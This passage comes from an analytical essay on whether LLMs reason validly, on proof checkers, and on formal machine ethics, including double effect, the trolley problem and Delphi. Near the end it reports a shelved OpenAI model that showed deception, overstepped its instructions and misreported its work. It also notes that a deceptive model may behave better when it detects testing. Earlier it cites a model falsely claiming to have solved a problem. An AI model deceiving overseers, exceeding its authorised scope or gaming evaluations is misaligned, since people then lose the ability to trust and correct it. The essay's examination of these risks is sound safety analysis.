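which is 1 if there are no such proofs and 0 if all of them are like this. GPT-5.2 scored 0.62, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou take this to mean a nearly 40% chance that a given proof conflicts with the model's own judgments. That overstates it, because the logarithm exaggerates small shares. Solving the formula for f gives about 0.2, or one proof in five. For GPT-5, which scored 0.27, the share is just over half.

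In 2023 Arkoudas thought that GPT-4 lacked the concept of entailment. The newer models can often tell whether a conclusion follows, but they fail to apply this ability throughout a long proof. They therefore still don't reason reliably, although checking can partly fix this.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, looked for hidden errors in reasoning written in ordinary English. They gave 1,083 problems to each of ten models, which produced 10,830 chains of reasoning. GPT-4o translated the premises and every step into first-order logic. The theorem prover Vampire then tested whether each step followed from the premises, and whether the steps that passed together proved the answer. In one case, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether Fiona is not big. It proved that Anne is big instead, but its answer about Fiona happened to be right.

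Models trained for reasoning did much better than general ones. Some of the problems use invented words ("every gorpus is a zumpus"), like the floozerbak test but on a larger scale. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was fully valid on more than 96% of these problems, whereas Llama 3.1 8B often got the right answer without a valid proof.

This method is close to the lab's remedy, and it has a serious weakness. It failed to analyse about 1% of the cases in the two formulaic sets of problems, but 32% in FOLIO, a set written in more natural English. Most failures came from the translation, as when GPT-4o left out the fact that the group BtoB 4u is a boy band, which the proof needed. Zheng and colleagues also had an answer key, and their software had GPT-4o translate a problem again when Vampire's result disagreed with it. An intelligence analyst has no answer key, so a mistranslation could pass as verified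 reasoning.

### New theorems and old forecasts

In 2026 LLMs began to settle famous open problems. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

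In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Roughly, a wave can focus sharply at one moment but can't stay that concentrated for long. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room you need to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a version in Lean, the proof checker, followed a day later.

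In the Mind Matters News interview of about 2021, Bringsjord said that machines can't handle questions whose data isn't already on the internet. His examples were solving the problem about apples and primes ("no chance") and writing the short story from one sentence ("absolutely not"), and current models can do both.

His third forecast concerned mathematics. He said that if mathematicians' work on infinite objects really follows an algorithm, somebody should produce it so that AI can make meaningful contributions alongside humans, and "it's never happened". The claim that AI had never made such contributions was doubtful even then, because in 1996 EQP, a theorem prover from his own logicist tradition, had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. The new results of 2026 make the claim plainly false, though they don't show that all mathematical thought is algorithmic.

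He also argued that AI has failed so often that we should conclude, by induction, that there is a fundamental problem. That is a reasonable way to argue, but successes have to count too, and AI has since overcome most of the failures he listed.

### Errors, understanding and guarantees

"LLMs can't reason validly" may mean that they never do, or that they sometimes don't. The errors in these studies establish only that they sometimes don't. The local smoothing proof refutes the claim that they never do, because it is a valid proof of a hard theorem. Luck can't plausibly explain a long argument in which every step passes Lean. Nor could the model have been right for the wrong reasons, since its reasons are the steps of the proof, which Lean checked.

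The weaker claim is still true. *Viva La Vida* (2026), an October paper about teams of models that search for proofs, includes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro produced two false claims: that it had solved a problem and that a known bound could be improved. But the lab's slides are about the LLMs of October 2023, and models make fewer errors now than they did then, so a claim about the current error rate should include a date.

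These results are barely relevant if the lab means that the models understand nothing. Scores and proofs are evidence of what a system can do, and Bringsjord, who accepts the Chinese Room argument, thinks no such performance is enough for understanding. Keller and Eisenmann reply to a different argument, that LLMs can't be thinking because their developers trained them only to predict text. They argue that a simple training goal doesn't limit a system to simple abilities. They also describe how hard LLMs' behaviour is to interpret. GPT-3.5 could predict that someone would be misled by a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but it often made the wrong prediction when the bag was transparent. Later research traced many such errors to missing knowledge about transparent bags rather than to an inability to represent beliefs.

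The claim that LLMs offer no guarantee holds up best. Test scores can't refute it. Suppose a model solved all 400 problems in a random sample. Its true error rate could still be about 0.75%, since a model with that rate would get a perfect score about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.0075)^400 ≈ 0.05.

Asking another model to check the work helps, but it isn't a guarantee either. *LemmaBench* (2026) describes a correct proof that GPT-5 rejected because of one unjustified remark, even though GPT-5 granted that the main argument was correct and that it didn't rely on the remark. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the proof. In the run from *Viva La Vida*, two models reviewed the false proof and rejected it. The request to the third model failed, but the software recorded the failure as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous.

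A proof checker doesn't depend on the judgment of any model. Suppose that a model writes a correct proof on one attempt in ten, and that its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct proof in 30 attempts is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

A checker lets the user discard the proofs that fail, instead of having 30 proofs and no good way to tell which to believe. The model is still as unreliable as before, and it may never succeed on some problems, but the proofs that pass are valid. The local smoothing result therefore counts against the lab's view of what LLMs can do, but supports its demand for checking. Nine mathematicians checked the unit distance disproof, according to The Decoder. They are a good safeguard but can make mistakes.

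Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement it receives. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, which is feasible because they have already defined their terms exactly. This check is much harder for a report about ports and machine parts, where a valid proof may start from a bad translation or a false premise.

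## The argument that ethical machines need logic and proof

An analyst can ignore bad advice from a language model, but a robot that acts on its own conclusions may do harm before anyone can object. Bringsjord was making this point long before LLMs existed. In a set of slides, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), he asked how people could know "ahead of time" that robots in hospitals, police forces and armies would behave ethically. He answered that every action they perform must be provably permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen. At its strongest, the argument is:

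1. Some machines can do harm that nobody can undo, so people need to know in advance that they won't do it.
2. Testing covers only some of the situations a machine may meet, and the harmful one may be among the rest.
3. A proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions.
4. Therefore people should use such machines only if they have a proof that rules out the harm.

"Enumerative induction will get us killed," wrote Bringsjord, using the term for inferring that what held in the observed cases holds in all cases. He is right about what tests and proofs can show, but his demand for certainty is harder to defend, since people board aircraft and undergo surgery without proof that nothing will go wrong. The case for demanding proof is stronger for robots than for surgeons, though, because a flaw in a robot's software is in every copy, while a surgeon's mistake harms one patient.

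None of this requires the machine itself to reason in logic, because somebody could in principle prove things about any kind of machine. The lab makes a separate argument for that requirement in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur et al., 2023). Bringsjord and Govindarajulu wrote the paper with Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin and Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester, computer scientists who work on machine ethics. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that ethical principles are statements, such as "It's impermissible to steal", and that statistical machine learning cannot express them. They conclude that automating ethics with machine learning alone is "mathematically impossible".

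This doesn't follow, because a system can keep to a rule without expressing it, as a dog can learn to stay off the sofa. An LLM can also express the rule. But training doesn't guarantee that the system will keep to the rule, so the lab's case depends on the argument about proof.

### From an ethical code to an operating system

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call their method the Four Steps. People choose an ethical theory and a more specific code, such as the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, and logicians express the code in a cognitive calculus. A theorem prover works out what the code requires. Engineers build this reasoning into an operating system and install it in a robot. The method doesn't depend on any one ethical theory, and the lab has worked with several, including divine-command ethics, which Bringsjord prefers.

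A typical conclusion has the form O(χ, a, α), which means that in context χ, agent a ought to perform action α. Suppose the code includes a rule that a human command creates an obligation. If a human has commanded α, the prover can infer O(χ, a, α), and a checker can confirm that this step matches the rule.

Because engineers often add new software to a robot, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that ethical controls belong in the operating system. They imagine a hospital robot in 2084, with a newly bought empathy module, caring for a dying man whose young daughter will probably end up on the streets. The robot comes across an old television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and decides to do the same.

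In their logical version of the story, the empathy module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs. The robot also has this information:

- The patient needs money, and taking care of that need means giving him some.
- To give money, the robot must have money.
- It can get money only by selling drugs or by some other, legal activity.
- No other legal activity is open to it.
- Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot must not do anything illegal.

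Each module passes when checked separately, but together the statements imply that the robot will do something it must not do. An ordinary theorem prover found this contradiction. The robot could then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that removes the conflict.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore want every robot's operating system to include an ethical layer between its high-level software and its sensors and motors. The layer would have to approve every planned action and, ideally, every new module. The modules could use neural networks or even random choice, as long as each came with a description of its knowledge and of what it classifies as obligatory, optional or forbidden.

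This is a good way to catch problems that arise only when harmless parts work together. But the two wrote the descriptions in their example by hand. Getting an accurate description of a neural network is much harder, and the proof covers only the description. They also admitted that the lab had no access to the operating systems of hospital or military robots, and that very few people have the training to verify software formally.

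### Double effect and the runaway trolley

The lab's best-developed example is the doctrine of double effect, a principle with roots in Aquinas about actions that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, applied it to two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, a robot can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one other person. In the other, the robot can stop the trolley only by pushing that person in front of it.

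The program permits an action only if it meets these conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit is greater than a set amount, γ.
3. The robot intends at least one good effect.
4. The robot intends none of the bad effects.
5. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

The informal doctrine also requires the robot to prefer not being in the situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this requirement out of the program because reasoning about what an agent would prefer in other circumstances is hard to automate.

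They set γ at 0.5 and the value of each death at −1. If we count each death once, diverting and pushing both cost one life instead of two, so the net benefit is

(−1) − (−2) = 1,

which is above 0.5. Neither action is forbidden in itself. The premises say that the robot ought to save the two people, and a rule of the calculus turns an obligation that the robot recognises into an intention, so it intends a good effect. Nothing in the premises lets the prover derive an intention to kill the third person.

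The two actions differ in whether the harm is a means to the good effect. To test this, the program deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect, here the third person, and checks whether the good effect still occurs. If nobody is on the side track, the diverted trolley still misses the two people, so the death is a side effect and diverting passes. If there is nobody to push, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die, so the harm is a means and pushing fails. The prover's checks on both versions took about 1.1 seconds, not counting the simulation of the trolley's movements.

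The verdict matches what many people think, but the test is rough. The person's body would stop the trolley even if the person survived, so one could argue that the death isn't a means in either version. The program can't separate the death from the body's effect on the trolley because it deletes the person. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect".

A later version allows harm as a means if the robot knows that only it will be harmed. The robot is then allowed to throw itself in front of the trolley, but still not to push a bystander. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) point out in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the logic then needs a way to represent beliefs about oneself, because a robot might know that unit 7 will be destroyed without knowing that it is unit 7.

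### What the guarantee depends on

Proving that a system meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. In the joint paper, Dennis gives the example of a smart home that should turn on the lights so that people can get out at night. Lights use electricity, and if the engineers have listed this as a harm and the system counts it as intended, the doctrine of double effect forbids turning them on. The reasoning is correct, but the engineers described the situation badly.

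The double-effect paper itself seems to contain an error of this kind. In words, the first condition is that the action is not forbidden. The printed formula is

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)),

where Γ is the program's background information, ⊬ means "does not prove", t is the time and σ is the situation. The part beginning with O says that the agent ought not to perform the action, so the ¬ in front of it turns this into a statement that the action is permitted. Read literally, the formula requires that there be no proof that the action is permitted. This is presumably a slip, and a human reader can see from the words what the formula should be. A theorem prover has only the formula.

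The lab reasonably replies that people can read a written specification and correct it, whereas nobody can find a misplaced "not" in the weights of a neural network. Dennis also recommends model checking, in which a program checks whether a property holds in every course of events in a finite model of a scenario. That would expose many mistakes, although somebody still has to state the property correctly.

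False premises can also come from the robot's own sensors. If its camera misses a second person on the side track, the prover may approve an action that kills both people. The 2017 program cannot handle uncertainty, and ShadowAdjudicator, which weighs conflicting reports, only partly solves this problem. In the self-sacrifice version, the net-benefit condition depends on what the robot believes, so a robot that wrongly believes the side track is empty can satisfy the condition and still kill somebody. We might not blame the robot for that mistake, but it would still have done what Bringsjord worried about in 2006, which was robots killing people.

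Better sensors wouldn't resolve dilemmas, since people disagree about the right answer even when they agree on the facts. The lab replies that its method works with any credible ethical theory and that people should choose the theory. The choice matters a great deal because, according to Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, the main ethical theories are inconsistent with one another, and Confucian ethics rejects double effect. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that simply combined two inconsistent theories could prove that every action is permitted. The two admit they don't yet have a solution they can recommend.

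*Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes a solution based on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's principle that you must respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as your own. Gewirth thought nobody could deny this principle without contradicting themselves. Two other researchers, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, have formalised his argument and checked it with a theorem prover. Their work shows that the principle follows from the premises, but a critic can still reject a premise. The principle would also leave open what to do when one person's freedom conflicts with another's well-being.

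Finally, the search for a proof may never end. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this but reply that people who verify software face the same difficulty and routinely overcome it. An obvious safeguard is a time limit after which the robot refuses to act, but in the trolley case two people die if the robot does nothing.

The program treats two conditions, that an action is not forbidden and that the robot doesn't intend the harm, as met when it finds no proof to the contrary. If it stops searching too early, it may permit an action that a longer search would have ruled out. A proof checker can't catch this mistake, because there is no proof to check. Bringsjord's 2006 requirement was stricter because it called for a proof that each action is permissible. Govindarajulu and colleagues did not prove that their algorithm finds every proof it should, leaving that for future work.

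### Where the authors of the joint paper agree

Nallur and colleagues agree on more than a reader would expect from the lab's rhetoric. All four think that logicians can formalise ethical reasoning well enough for many applications, and that most current systems whose decisions have ethical consequences should use a formal method. They also agree that testing, consulting the people affected and monitoring systems in use are essential for now, and that people should not hand over their moral responsibility to a machine.

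Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want a future in which only formally verified systems can take certain ethically important actions. But Dennis sees the choice of method as partly an engineering question, since some systems may need rigorous ethical reasoning behind every decision, others may need only a module that enforces a few clear rules, and machine learning may sometimes be enough.

Nallur objects to choosing a single ethical theory at the start, because several principles usually apply. His example is a robot with a camera that lets relatives and carers check on an elderly patient. The carer needs access, but the patient expects privacy in the bedroom. He would have the robot choose the principle that the people involved prefer in that kind of case. This makes the robot more flexible, but leaves open what it should do when the carer and the patient prefer different principles.

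Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also disagree with Nallur and Dennis about whether artificial moral agents already exist. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu present their existence as a theorem, because they define a moral agent as an artificial agent capable of the Four Steps. Nallur and Dennis accept that the conclusion follows from the definitions but doubt that the definitions capture what people mean. The lab's argument about "real learning" has the same weakness, since it also depends on a definition that may not capture what people mean.

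### Learned judgement and hybrids

The main alternative is to learn moral judgement from examples. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On new examples from the same collection, it matched the human label 92.8% of the time.

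Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for starting with examples. Rules conflict in ordinary life, as when telling the truth would hurt someone you love, and a large collection of judgements captures how people handle such cases. Starting with examples also gives researchers less opportunity to impose their own values. These are advantages over choosing a theory first. But Jiang and colleagues also report that Delphi's judgements reproduce its annotators' prejudices and take little account of other cultures.

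Agreement with annotators is also a limited measure of ethical competence, because the annotators may be wrong. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of LLMs and found that the papers mostly test whether the models match human judgements on carefully chosen cases. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first Delphi paper, objects that a system built to predict moral judgements ends up making them. Jiang and colleagues don't endorse every judgement in their collection and favour hybrids in which general principles correct what a model has learned.

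Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose using ethical theory to work out what would have to be true for an action to be right, and data to find out whether it is true. They object to purely learned ethics because we can't infer how people ought to behave from how they do behave. A chatbot that learns from racist messages, for example, will imitate them. They credit Bringsjord's group as the first they know of to express philosophical principles such as double effect in deontic logic.

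Suppose somebody steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. Kim and colleagues ask whether he could rationally believe that everyone with those reasons might do the same while his reasons still held. In their notation, an action A for reasons C passes only if

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)),

where ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons to justify the action. The theft fails, because shops would install better security and he could no longer get away with it. Data come in at this point, since researchers could ask shop owners how they would react. Similarly, an ambulance shouldn't use its siren on every trip if drivers would then start to ignore sirens.

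This keeps popular opinion from deciding what is right, but the result depends on how the reasons are described. A thief could include so many details about himself that his reasons would apply to hardly anyone else, and the test might then permit the theft. Kim and colleagues prevent this by requiring the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. For a machine, the programmer has to state those reasons honestly. If a learned model is used to determine the facts, the verdict is no more reliable than the model.

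Engineers can sometimes prove something about a system with learned parts without analysing those parts. Imagine a delivery robot in which a neural network chooses a speed v, in km/h, and a controller passes min(v, 5) to the motors. Since min(v, 5) ≤ 5, the controller never sends a command above 5 km/h, whatever the network does. This works because speed is easy to define and the controller can limit it directly.

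Double effect is harder to enforce in this way because it depends on intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hope to apply their conditions as a layer on top of other systems, including neural networks, if those systems reveal what they intend. In their example, two self-driving cars each hit a dog to avoid a person. Both cars act the same way, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so it fails the test. They say that verification is impossible if a system is a black box, and that asking the system about its intentions means relying on its honesty.

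### What OpenAI's tests could show

OpenAI faced the problem of honesty in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done.

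Testing was useful here. A single bad result shows that a model can misbehave, and comparing failure rates can show that one model is worse than another. OpenAI didn't need a proof to decide against the release, so Bringsjord's line about induction getting us killed is too sweeping.

A good result would have shown less, because a test can miss rare failures that still add up in use. A model that oversteps its instructions once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without a violation, but users who gave it a million similar tasks could expect about 100 violations. Real use may also differ from the tests, and a deceptive model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

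Formal methods could help more with one of OpenAI's two evaluations than with the other. If a user authorises a model to change the files in one folder, an operating system can block changes anywhere else, and engineers can try to prove that the block works. This is a modest version of the lab's ethical layer. The operating system can also record the model's actions, so people needn't rely on the model's report. But a model can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make, and nobody has a formal definition of a misleading answer that a theorem prover could apply.
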